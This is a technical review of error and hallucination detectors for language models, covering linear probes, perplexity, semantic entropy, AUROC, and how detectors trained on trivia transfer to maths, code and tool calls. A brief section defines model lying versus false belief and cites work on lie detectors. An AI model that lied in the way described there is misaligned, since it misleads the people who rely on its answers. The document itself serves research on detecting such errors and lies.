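# Do Error Detectors Trained on Trivia Work on Reasoning, Code and Agent Actions?

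## What error detectors measure and what it means for one to transfer

An error detector is a classifier or a score that estimates whether a language model's output is wrong. It uses what the model produces while answering, which may be the text, the probabilities of the words, or the internal numbers behind those probabilities. It is useful because it takes little compute, since it doesn't look up facts, run programs or redo calculations. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) describes the intended use for code, which is to pick out the outputs that need a slower check, such as running tests, and not to replace that check.

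Much of the literature calls error detection "hallucination detection". Strictly, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported, which excludes many errors, such as a program that stops one item too early. But many authors also use the term for wrong sums and broken programs, so a paper on "hallucination detection" may concern any sort of error.

### Why trivia came first

Training an error detector requires many model outputs, each marked right or wrong, and trivia questions supply them with little effort. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) wanted free-form answers, because a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and those lucky guesses make the labels less reliable. They also wanted answers that could be graded without a human, and questions of moderate difficulty for models, so that there would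 be plenty of both right and wrong answers. Their main source was TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions, from which they drew about 60,000.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors and listed the data on which each one's original paper, or a standard later benchmark, had tested it. The list has 17 entries because one method has two variants. Nine entries include TriviaQA, one explicitly mentions coding tasks, and none mentions tool calls, which are the structured requests a model uses to run a function, search or program.

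### What changes outside trivia

First, outputs get longer when a detector moves beyond trivia. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), answers to factual questions and simple maths problems averaged 96 characters, and short biographies averaged 442. Even a 442-character biography contains several claims, some true and some false, so a single label of right or wrong no longer fits the whole output. The researchers split 21 biographies into 150 claims and marked each claim by hand.

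Worked solutions in mathematics cause a different difficulty because the final answer comes after a stretch of reasoning. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests two ways this can hurt a detector: the answer is in a new position, and a detector that averages over the whole text dilutes the part that matters. Software agents' trajectories differ even more from trivia answers. A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls and observations on one task, and much of that text comes from the tools, not the model.

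The meaning of "wrong" also changes with the task. A trivia answer is wrong if it disagrees with the reference answer, and a program is wrong if it fails a test. A tool call can be well formed and still name the wrong tool or carry the wrong argument. When a model reviews code, both the program and the model's judgment of it can be wrong. Campos and colleagues distinguish program correctness, which is whether the code passes its tests, from verdict correctness, which is whether the model's yes or no about the code is right. For example, if a model rejects a broken program, its verdict is correct even though the program is not.

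A detector's score also depends on how answers are marked right or wrong. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) points out that test cases give code a clearer standard than long prose has, and Campos and colleagues marked code by running them. Li and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, mark everything from trivia to programs to tool calls by comparison with reference answers. This keeps the labels uniform across tasks, but it is a weaker standard for code, because two correct programs can look very different and a reader can miss a bug that a test would catch. The code scores in the two studies therefore measure different things. Even on short factual questions, Srey and colleagues got better results when they trained the same probes on labels from a language-model judge than on labels based on word overlap with the reference.

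Finally, errors become more or less common, which strongly affects the share of a detector's alarms that are false. Across the test sets of Campos and colleagues, the share of programs that passed ranged from 24% to 80%. On versions of the same problems, 42% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's Python programs passed, compared with 24% of its C++ programs.

### False beliefs, failed computations and lies

A model can give a wrong answer because it has a false belief or because it is lying, and the two answers can look the same. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) gives working definitions of both. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing pushes it to mislead, provided that it answers related questions consistently. The belief is false if that answer is wrong. A lie is a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made so that someone will accept it as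 true.

A failed computation differs from both. In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. A model that answers 62 may have all its facts right and set the problem up properly but added wrong, and it may well get 72 on a second attempt.

Detectors differ in which of these they can catch. Farquhar and colleagues designed theirs for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. They exclude misconceptions absorbed in training, lies told for a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, all of which can produce the same wrong answer every time.

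The mix of causes varies by task. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors as caused by missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by something in the prompt, or unstable inference, where small changes in sampling change the result. Wrong knowledge accounted for 47.6% of errors on TriviaQA and 7.2% on GSM8K. Distraction rose from 11.2% on TriviaQA to 47.1% on GSM8K, and unstable inference rose from 2.4% to 20.0%. The sorting rules differed between the two datasets, so the exact figures are not closely comparable, but the rules alone are unlikely to explain gaps this wide. A detector trained on trivia is therefore fitted mostly to errors in which the model lacked a fact or had one wrong.

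Another reason to keep lies separate from errors is that a lie is not always an error. Suppose a model consistently answers, when asked plainly, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. That answer is an error but not a lie. If the model is then pressured to mislead and answers Canberra, it has lied by Ren and colleagues' definition, even though the answer is correct. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) follows a stricter definition in which a speaker must know the correct answer to lie, so every lie is untrue. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses probabilities on simple factual questions to distinguish lying from hallucination. It defines the hallucination rate as 1 − P(truth) in ordinary use and the lying rate as 1 − P(truth | lying intent), which is the same quantity when the prompt gives the model a reason to deceive.

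*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) sampled five plain answers to each question and dropped the questions on which the model disagreed with the truth. This filter is right for studying lies because it leaves only questions the model can answer. It also removes every false belief from the test, so a good score is no evidence that the detector would catch one.

### What detectors read

The simplest detectors use only the model's text output. One method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1, then subtract that rating from 1 to get a risk score. Another is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Both work on commercial models that return only text, but the second requires several generations instead of one short extra reply.

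A second family uses token probabilities. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a language model assigns a probability to each one as it writes. Perplexity summarises them over an answer of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token) )

Perplexity is 2 if every token had probability 0.5, and 10 if every token had probability 0.1. High perplexity means that the model assigned low probability to its own wording. But perplexity can be high even when only the phrasing is uncertain. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them.

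Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, deals with this by grouping sampled answers by meaning. Two answers share a group if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model or a smaller model built for the purpose. With p as the share of probability in each group,

semantic entropy = −Σ p · log p

If five samples of equal weight all mean Paris, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If three mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the entropy is −(0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.4 · log 0.4) = 0.67. Five different cities give log 5 = 1.61. Grouping mistakes can cause false alarms. When asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method raised a false alarm because it counted these as two meanings. The method can also miss an error when the model holds a firm false belief, because five identical wrong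 answers have an entropy of 0.

The families overlap a little, because Farquhar and colleagues also give a version of semantic entropy that only counts the answers in each group and so needs only text. Another method in the second family asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" or "Yes" instead of the written reply. Perplexity, semantic entropy and this last method are training-free scores, meaning that they need no labelled examples.

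The third family of detectors uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally at each layer for each token. The activations for one token at one layer form a vector h with several thousand entries. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes h and returns a score. Outsiders can read activations only in models whose weights are public, so the studies use models such as Llama and Qwen rather than the strongest commercial systems.

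A question-only probe uses the model's activations after the last word of the question, before the model has written anything. It can only estimate how likely the model is to succeed at that question, so it gives different attempts at the same question the same score. An answer probe uses activations from during or after the answer, so it may be able to detect a mistake in a particular attempt.

### Two linear probes

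Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, use the standard logistic-regression probe. It gives each entry of h a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability:

P(right | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

Here θ is the vector of weights and b a constant. Fitting means choosing θ and b to minimise

(1/N) · Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)·|θ|²

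over N labelled answers, with yᵢ = +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, which stops the probe from memorising accidents of the training set.

The difference-of-means probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues involves no such search. They average the activations behind right answers to get μ_true and those behind wrong answers to get μ_false. Then w = μ_true − μ_false points from the wrong cluster to the right one, μ = ½(μ_true + μ_false) is the midpoint, and

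score(h) = (h − μ)·w/|w|

Suppose activations have only two entries, with μ_true = (4, 1) and μ_false = (1, 5). Then w = μ_true − μ_false = (3, −4), |w| = 5, and the midpoint is μ = (2.5, 3). An activation h = (4, 3) differs from the midpoint by (1.5, 0), so its score is (1.5 · 3)/5 = 0.9, which puts it on the side of the right answers. A higher score means a safer answer, so the risk score is the negative, −0.9.

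Both probes reduce to a direction in activation space, called the correctness direction, which is θ in one case and w in the other. The two generally differ because logistic regression can give less weight to entries that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the two methods on prepared pairs of factual and hallucinated text, across three models and three datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, projection onto the difference of means scored 0.834 and regularised logistic regression scored 0.952. When they removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations, detection fell to 0.499. Detection in their data therefore required that direction, though a good deal of usable signal lay outside it.

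Neither probe needs much data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 labelled questions, and with 2,560 they matched the result from the full training set of 48,540. Srey and colleagues found that more elaborate, non-linear probes helped little where the activations were already informative and generally did worse on new datasets.

### AUROC by hand, and what it leaves out

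The last comparison uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives nine pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right answers, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones.

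Someone using the scores has to choose a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the detector raises an alarm. If the detector is then used on two new tasks, every score might be half its old value on one, while the scores cluster near the top of the range on the other.

| Task | Wrong answers | Right answers | AUROC | Errors flagged at 0.5 | Right answers flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.78 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
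| Scores halved | 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.78 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Scores crowded upwards | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.78 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The order has not changed, so the AUROC is the same, but the old threshold no longer works in either direction. In real detectors too, good ranking and well-scaled scores do not always go together. *HalluScan* (2026) compares six methods on AUROC and on calibration error, the average gap between the probability a detector reports and the observed frequency of errors. The best-calibrated method ranked fourth on AUROC. A different method, which tests whether one text implies another, put 74% of all its scores in the top tenth of the scale, whether or not the output was wrong.

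Pooling can also inflate a detector's score. If the test mixes easy and hard problems, a detector can get a good AUROC by identifying the hard ones. Campos and colleagues therefore also report within-problem AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same problem.

### Kinds of shift

An in-domain test fits and tests a detector on the same kind of task. A transfer test fits it on one kind of task and tests it on another without refitting. This restriction applies to design choices as well as weights. Campos and colleagues, for instance, chose the layer each probe reads using only data from the original task, because picking the layer that does best on the new task would mean using that task's labels. A training-free score has no weights to carry over, so a transfer test checks whether the score still ranks errors above right answers and whether a threshold set on the original task still works.

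"Another kind of task" covers several changes:

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The topic of factual questions | General trivia to the birth years of notable people |
| Answer format | The shape or length of the output | A short answer to a multiple-choice letter, or to a biography marked claim by claim |
| Type of error | The way in which outputs go wrong | A misremembered fact to a slip in a long calculation |
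| Programming language | The language, with the problems kept the same | Python to C++ |
| Benchmark | The test collection, with its style of problem and its marking | LiveCodeBench's algorithm puzzles to BigCodeBench's practical tasks with software libraries |

These shifts rarely occur one at a time. Going from TriviaQA to GSM8K changes the subject, the length of the output, the type of error and usually the error rate, so if a detector fails on GSM8K, we can't tell which change caused it. Srey and colleagues say that their move from short benchmark questions to claims in long free text changes the task, format, domain and unit of marking at once. The language shift in Campos and colleagues' study is the cleanest of these shifts, because they used the same problems in three languages and no problem seen in training in one language appeared in testing in another.

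Papers also use the word "task" differently, so "cross-task transfer" can mean a small change from the training data or a very large one. Srey and colleagues use "task" to mean an answer format, so going from trivia to science questions with short answers stays within a task, while going from trivia to yes-or-no questions crosses tasks. Azizian and colleagues treat each dataset as a task.

### What each study design can show

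In-domain tests show that a signal exists. Li and colleagues split each of their 17 datasets into training, validation and test portions and fitted the trainable detectors separately for each dataset. If a probe does well on tool calls in such a test, something in the activations correlates with wrong tool calls. This design doesn't test whether the same weights would work on anything else.

A transfer test applies a detector trained on one task to a different task. If the detector still identifies errors, it has transferred. If it fails, the new task may have no usable signal, or it may have a strong one along a different direction. Telling these apart requires training a second probe on the new task and comparing the two. Azizian and colleagues report their transfer results this way, as the drop in performance relative to a probe trained on the target task's own data.

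They also compare the probes using cosine similarity, θ₁·θ₂/(|θ₁||θ₂|), which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Across their pairs of datasets, more similar directions went with smaller losses, with a correlation of 0.59. Such comparisons suggest why transfer works or fails but don't prove it, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about a third of the variation in the losses and does not by itself establish a cause.

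Controls test whether a detector has learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanies errors in the training data but not errors in general. Answer length is an obvious candidate, so Lee and colleagues tested length alone and got AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61, far below their probes. *PARALLAX* (2026) applies a broader check, comparing each high-scoring detector with a classifier given only a text embedding, a numerical summary of the wording. A detector that cannot beat this baseline may owe its score to surface text. The paper also shuffles the test labels and looks for an AUROC near 0.5, but this is a weak safeguard because random labels give 0.5 on average for any fixed set of scores.

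Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results show why a text baseline is useful. They trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text alone, without the model's activations, and it slightly outperformed their question-only probe on TriviaQA. On questions about cities and notable people, the probe beat the best alternative by 5 to 22 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. Choosing between the two by their TriviaQA scores alone would therefore have favored the text classifier, which transfers less well.

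## Detectors fitted and tested on the same kind of task

When a probe trained on trivia fails on mathematics, a probe trained on mathematics shows whether there was any error signal to find. Code and every other task need the same comparison.

### Seventeen datasets under one protocol

OpenHalDet is the broadest test of this kind, with 17 datasets that include question answering, summaries, school mathematics, theorem problems, short Python programs and tool calls. Four models answered all 17: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B (8B means 8 billion parameters). For each model and dataset, Li and colleagues split the answers into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same share of wrong answers in each part. All 16 detectors scored the same answers. The researchers dropped any answer that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked as an abstention.

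The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors. SAPLMA is a supervised probe, a small neural network that reads the model's final-layer activations. The researchers trained a separate probe for each dataset, so its scores don't measure transfer. Perplexity and semantic entropy need no training, and semantic entropy used five extra answers per question. The question-answering column averages eight datasets. The mathematics column averages GSM8K and SVAMP, both collections of school word problems. The science column uses only TheoremQA, and the code column averages HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short Python functions.

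| Model | Detector | Question answering | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

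Detectors trained on mathematics can clearly detect errors in it. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA does slightly better on mathematics than on question answering, but trivia is easier than the question-answering average suggests. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA scores 0.92 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 with Qwen3-8B, while on GSM8K it scores 0.83 with both. If a trivia probe for Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 0.92 on TriviaQA to 0.65 on GSM8K, about 0.18 of the drop would come from the transfer and the other 0.09 from GSM8K being harder even for a probe trained on it.

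A detector based on attention, the weights a model uses to draw on earlier tokens, had similar results. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.83 on TriviaQA for all three models tested. On GSM8K, the detector stayed well above chance for all three, but its performance varied more. It did well on Qwen3-4B and only moderately well on the Llama and Mistral models.

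The results for code are weaker and vary more. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored 0.81 on HumanEval and 0.61 on MBPP, an average of 0.71, although the two datasets contain similar programming tasks. On Qwen3-8B, no detector scored above 0.65 on code. Li and colleagues also ran seven of the datasets on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, where the best detector scored 0.87 on TriviaQA, 0.77 on HumanEval and 0.78 on MBPP.

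Detectors did even worse on one-sentence summaries of news articles, where none exceeded 0.70 on any of the four main models. SAPLMA did better on answers based on retrieved documents, scoring 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.73 on Qwen3-8B. Its highest score on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.93, on tool calls.

Access to activations did not always help. On Llama-3.2-3B, asking the model whether its own program was correct scored 0.77 on code, against 0.73 for SAPLMA. Running time varied much more than accuracy. In a timing test on the same model, 100 examples took about 4.5 seconds with perplexity or SAPLMA and 444 seconds with semantic entropy, mostly because semantic entropy has to generate extra answers.

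### Why the code scores are uncertain

The labels for code are doubtful because GPT-4o-mini assigned them without running tests. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared GPT-4's verdicts on programs with the results of running them. GPT-4 accepted 72% of the correct Java programs, but also 50% of the wrong ones. Suppose a judge with those error rates marks 50 correct and 50 wrong programs. It would label 39 programs wrong, 25 of them correctly, and 61 programs right, 25 of them incorrectly. A detector that perfectly separated wrong programs from correct ones would have an AUROC of only 0.62 against these labels. GPT-4o-mini had reference solutions, so it may have made fewer mistakes. Bad labels can also raise a score, since a probe trained on a judge's labels can learn to predict the judge's mistakes.

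HumanEval is also very small. It has 164 problems, so a fifth of it is about 33. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B fit a test set with 10 programs of one kind and 23 of the other, which makes 230 pairs. If 10 programs were wrong and one of them moved from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom, 23 pairs would change and the AUROC would fall by 0.10. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of A, with m wrong and n right answers, is

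SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (m·n)

SAPLMA's 0.81, with m = 10 and n = 23, has a standard error of about 0.09 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.99. Li and colleagues estimated intervals for Llama-3.2-3B by resampling the test items. On HumanEval, SAPLMA scored 0.78 (interval 0.56 to 0.94) and perplexity scored 0.53 (0.30 to 0.77). On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test answers, SAPLMA's interval was only 0.81 to 0.84. None of these intervals accounts for the variation from retraining the probe or sampling new answers.

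The scoring rule inflates AUROCs near chance. Li and colleagues choose the direction of each score using the test set, and none of their AUROCs is below 0.50, so a detector that ranks answers backwards seems to get credit for the reversed ranking. With 10 programs in one class and 23 in the other, random scores on HumanEval give an AUROC that differs from 0.50 by about 0.09 on average. A useless detector would therefore average about 0.59 when its direction is chosen this way. SAPLMA's 0.64 on HumanEval with Qwen3-8B is not much better.

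The mathematics results are based on few errors too, because strong models make few. SVAMP's test set has 140 problems, and the AUROCs for Qwen3-14B are consistent with 5 wrong solutions and 135 right ones. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer had an AUROC of 0.998 on SVAMP but 0.64 on GSM8K, so its average of 0.82 for mathematics depends heavily on the five SVAMP errors.

### Scores without a training set

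A change of task can alter both the accuracy of a training-free score and the range of values it produces.

The range of perplexity scores can change with the length of the answer. If a model gives the tokens in a three-token answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.1 and 0.99, the perplexity is 2.17. If the same uncertain token appears in a 100-token solution where every other token has a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1.03. A threshold of 1.5 chosen on short answers would flag the first case and miss the second, even if the uncertain token is the mistake in both.

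Semantic entropy has a different problem with worked solutions. It may put two correct solutions in separate groups because they reach the same number by different routes. If this happens with all five samples, the entropy is high even though they agree on the answer. This may be why semantic entropy scored only 0.51 on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B.

Results also depend on implementation. On TriviaQA, Li and colleagues report semantic entropy scores of 0.71 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.72 with Qwen3-8B, while *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports 0.85 and 0.82, so the benchmark's low figures are a poor guide to what the method can do. But *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also found that semantic entropy was less accurate outside trivia. With Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.88 on TriviaQA, 0.74 on biomedical questions and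 0.69 on a second medical set. A simple score based on the likelihood of the answer stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all three, so semantic entropy, which takes more compute, had lost its advantage on the second medical set.

A newer training-free score was designed for long solutions. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, borrow from methods that recognise when a classifier faces an input unlike its training data. They treat a language model as a classifier that picks one token from its vocabulary at each step, and measure how close another token came to being picked. If ĉ is the model's top choice, c is an alternative, h is the final activation vector, and w and b are the model's output weights and constants for each token, then

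distance(c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)·h + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / |w_ĉ − w_c|

This is how far h would have to move before c tied with ĉ. Suppose the output weights are (4, 0) for the token "72" and (0, 3) for "62", with no constants. At h = (2, 1), the two tokens score 8 and 3, and the distance is 5/5 = 1. At h = (1, 1), they score 4 and 3, and the distance is 1/5 = 0.2. The method, called fDBD, scales these distances by how far h is from an estimated average activation vector, then averages them over the alternative tokens and over every token of the answer. A small average indicates a high risk of error.

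Liu and colleagues compared it with older scores on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, and on two mathematics sets, GSM8K and the multiple-choice AQuA. They checked the final answers directly against the reference answers, without a language-model judge.

| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
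| Llama-3.2-3B | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | fDBD | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | fDBD | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The fDBD score beat perplexity by 0.03 to 0.10 in every case and did better on mathematics than on commonsense questions. Its advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. The method can be used on different tasks, but how much it helps depends on the form of the answer. A variant that used labelled training questions to choose how many alternatives to count gained only about 0.01.

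The model's own probability that its answer is true worked on Qwen but not on Llama. The 0.39 on AQuA means Llama tended to assign higher probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Reversing the direction of the score after seeing the labels, as OpenHalDet seems to do, would turn this into 0.61, which looks respectable.

Liu and colleagues argue that comparing samples works poorly for reasoning because there are many valid ways to solve a problem. Their results partly support this. On AQuA, a method that checks whether samples contradict the answer scored 0.66 with three samples and 0.67 with ten. But on GSM8K with Llama, simple word overlap between samples scored 0.74, better than perplexity.

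### Geometric scores that change with the subject

Other training-free scores summarise the shape of the activations or the pattern of attention across a whole answer. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores work equally well across subjects. They wrote questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a sequence, all with numerical answers. They then fed Llama-3.1-8B prewritten answers that were correct or off by some amount, and recorded its activations.

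One of the scores, the hidden score, stacks the activation vectors of an answer's m tokens into a matrix H and computes

hidden score = (1/m) · log det(H·Hᵀ)

It is larger when the vectors point in more varied directions, which earlier work associated with hallucination. The attention score is the average logarithm of the attention each token pays to itself. For the largest errors, the AUROCs were:

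| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The hidden score was better on multiplication, and the attention score was better on history. The best layers were 30 and 31 for multiplication and around 14 to 16 for the other subjects. Each figure in the table comes from the layer that worked best on that column's data, so a user who had to choose a layer in advance could expect worse results.

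Pooling lowers the AUROC because the subjects have different baseline scores. Suppose that in multiplication a correct answer scores 10 and a wrong one 12, while in history a correct answer scores 20 and a wrong one 22. The score separates correct from wrong answers perfectly within each subject. But in the pooled data, the wrong multiplication answer scores lower than the correct history answer, so only three of the four correct-wrong pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

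Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, computed the score for each copy, and measured how many standard deviations the original's score lay from the copies' average. For the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96 and of the attention score from 0.55 to 0.89.

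These conditions favoured the correction. The researchers made both the wrong answers and the copies by shifting a number. If the correct product is 2438 and the answer is 2440, one of the copies is the correct answer, which makes the error easier to spot. A program or a proof has no such obvious set of close alternatives. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and the model's own mistakes might look different.

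### Predicting success before the answer

The detectors described so far mostly score an answer that already exists. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes on mathematics and code using only the question, by fitting logistic regression to activations from the end of the prompt. For most of the mathematics results, the probes predicted whether the most common of five sampled answers was right, and for LiveCodeBench they predicted whether at least one of five programs was correct.

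On MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems in its test set, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.85. A classifier using only the words of the question scored 0.76, and question length alone scored 0.68, so the activations provided some information beyond the wording. Using such probes to choose which of five models should answer each problem matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive model at about 30% of its cost.

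Much of the signal in the code results comes from which problems look hard. On LiveCodeBench, probes for two small coding models scored 0.91 and 0.90, while the question-word classifier scored 0.86 and 0.84. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the classifier did better than the probe, with 0.83 against 0.81. The target also covers five programs at once, so these scores are not evidence that a probe could pick out the broken ones.

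Thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, appear harder to predict from the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of thinking. AMC and AIME are school mathematics contests, and AIME is harder.

| Thinking level | MATH | AMC | GSM8K | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
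| High | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Problems in test set | 5,000 | 2,975 | 1,319 | 30 | 341 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the average score across mathematics sets falls from 0.78 to 0.64 as thinking increases. Most of that fall comes from AIME. At the high thinking level, the AIME scores are consistent with a test of 28 successes and 2 failures, which is far too few failures to judge a detector. The average for MATH and GSM8K alone falls from 0.81 to 0.77. The finding that a non-linear probe recovers much of the loss depends on the same two failures. That probe scored 0.86 on AIME at the high thinking level, but it did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

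The AMC results are better evidence of a decline, because that test set has 2,975 problems. As thinking increased from low to high, the model's accuracy rose from 60% to 84%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. One plausible reason is that success depends more on the reasoning, which a question-only probe cannot read. MATH shows no such decline, so more thinking does not weaken these probes on every kind of problem.

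## From trivia to mathematics and multi-step reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted their question-only probes on mathematics and code. To find out whether trivia is enough, researchers have to fit a detector on trivia alone and then test it on mathematics. The earliest such test dates from 2022, and its results already show much of the pattern seen in later tests.

### Early transfer tests

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a language model with 52 billion parameters to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 of them were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". For a predicted probability p, the average loss on that question is

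loss = −(2/3) · log p − (1/3) · log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 2/3, so training pushes the prediction towards the share of answers that are right. The prediction comes from the last token of the question, as in a question-only probe. But the researchers also updated the model's own weights, so their classifier is much more flexible than a linear probe on fixed activations.

They trained one version on TriviaQA only and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K. The table gives AUROCs, where a question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

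| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The classifier trained on trivia was even better at ranking arithmetic questions than trivia questions, but it did little better than chance on GSM8K. The examples in the GSM8K prompt included worked solutions, so the model wrote out its reasoning, and the classifier had to predict from the question alone whether that reasoning would lead to a correct answer. The GSM8K figures are also less certain than the others because there were few GSM8K problems that the model got right more than half the time.

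The predicted probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a classifier that always predicts 0.5 gets 0.25. The classifier trained on trivia did much worse than that on LAMBADA, with a score of 0.43, because it gave almost every question a low probability. On arithmetic, adding the other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.99 but cut the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.04.

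CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had less success with probes for tasks in which a model writes from source material. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, probes trained on two such tasks did poorly on a third. The researchers suggested that each probe might have learned quirks of its training data, and that a larger mixture of tasks might fix this, but also that there might be no consistent signal to find.

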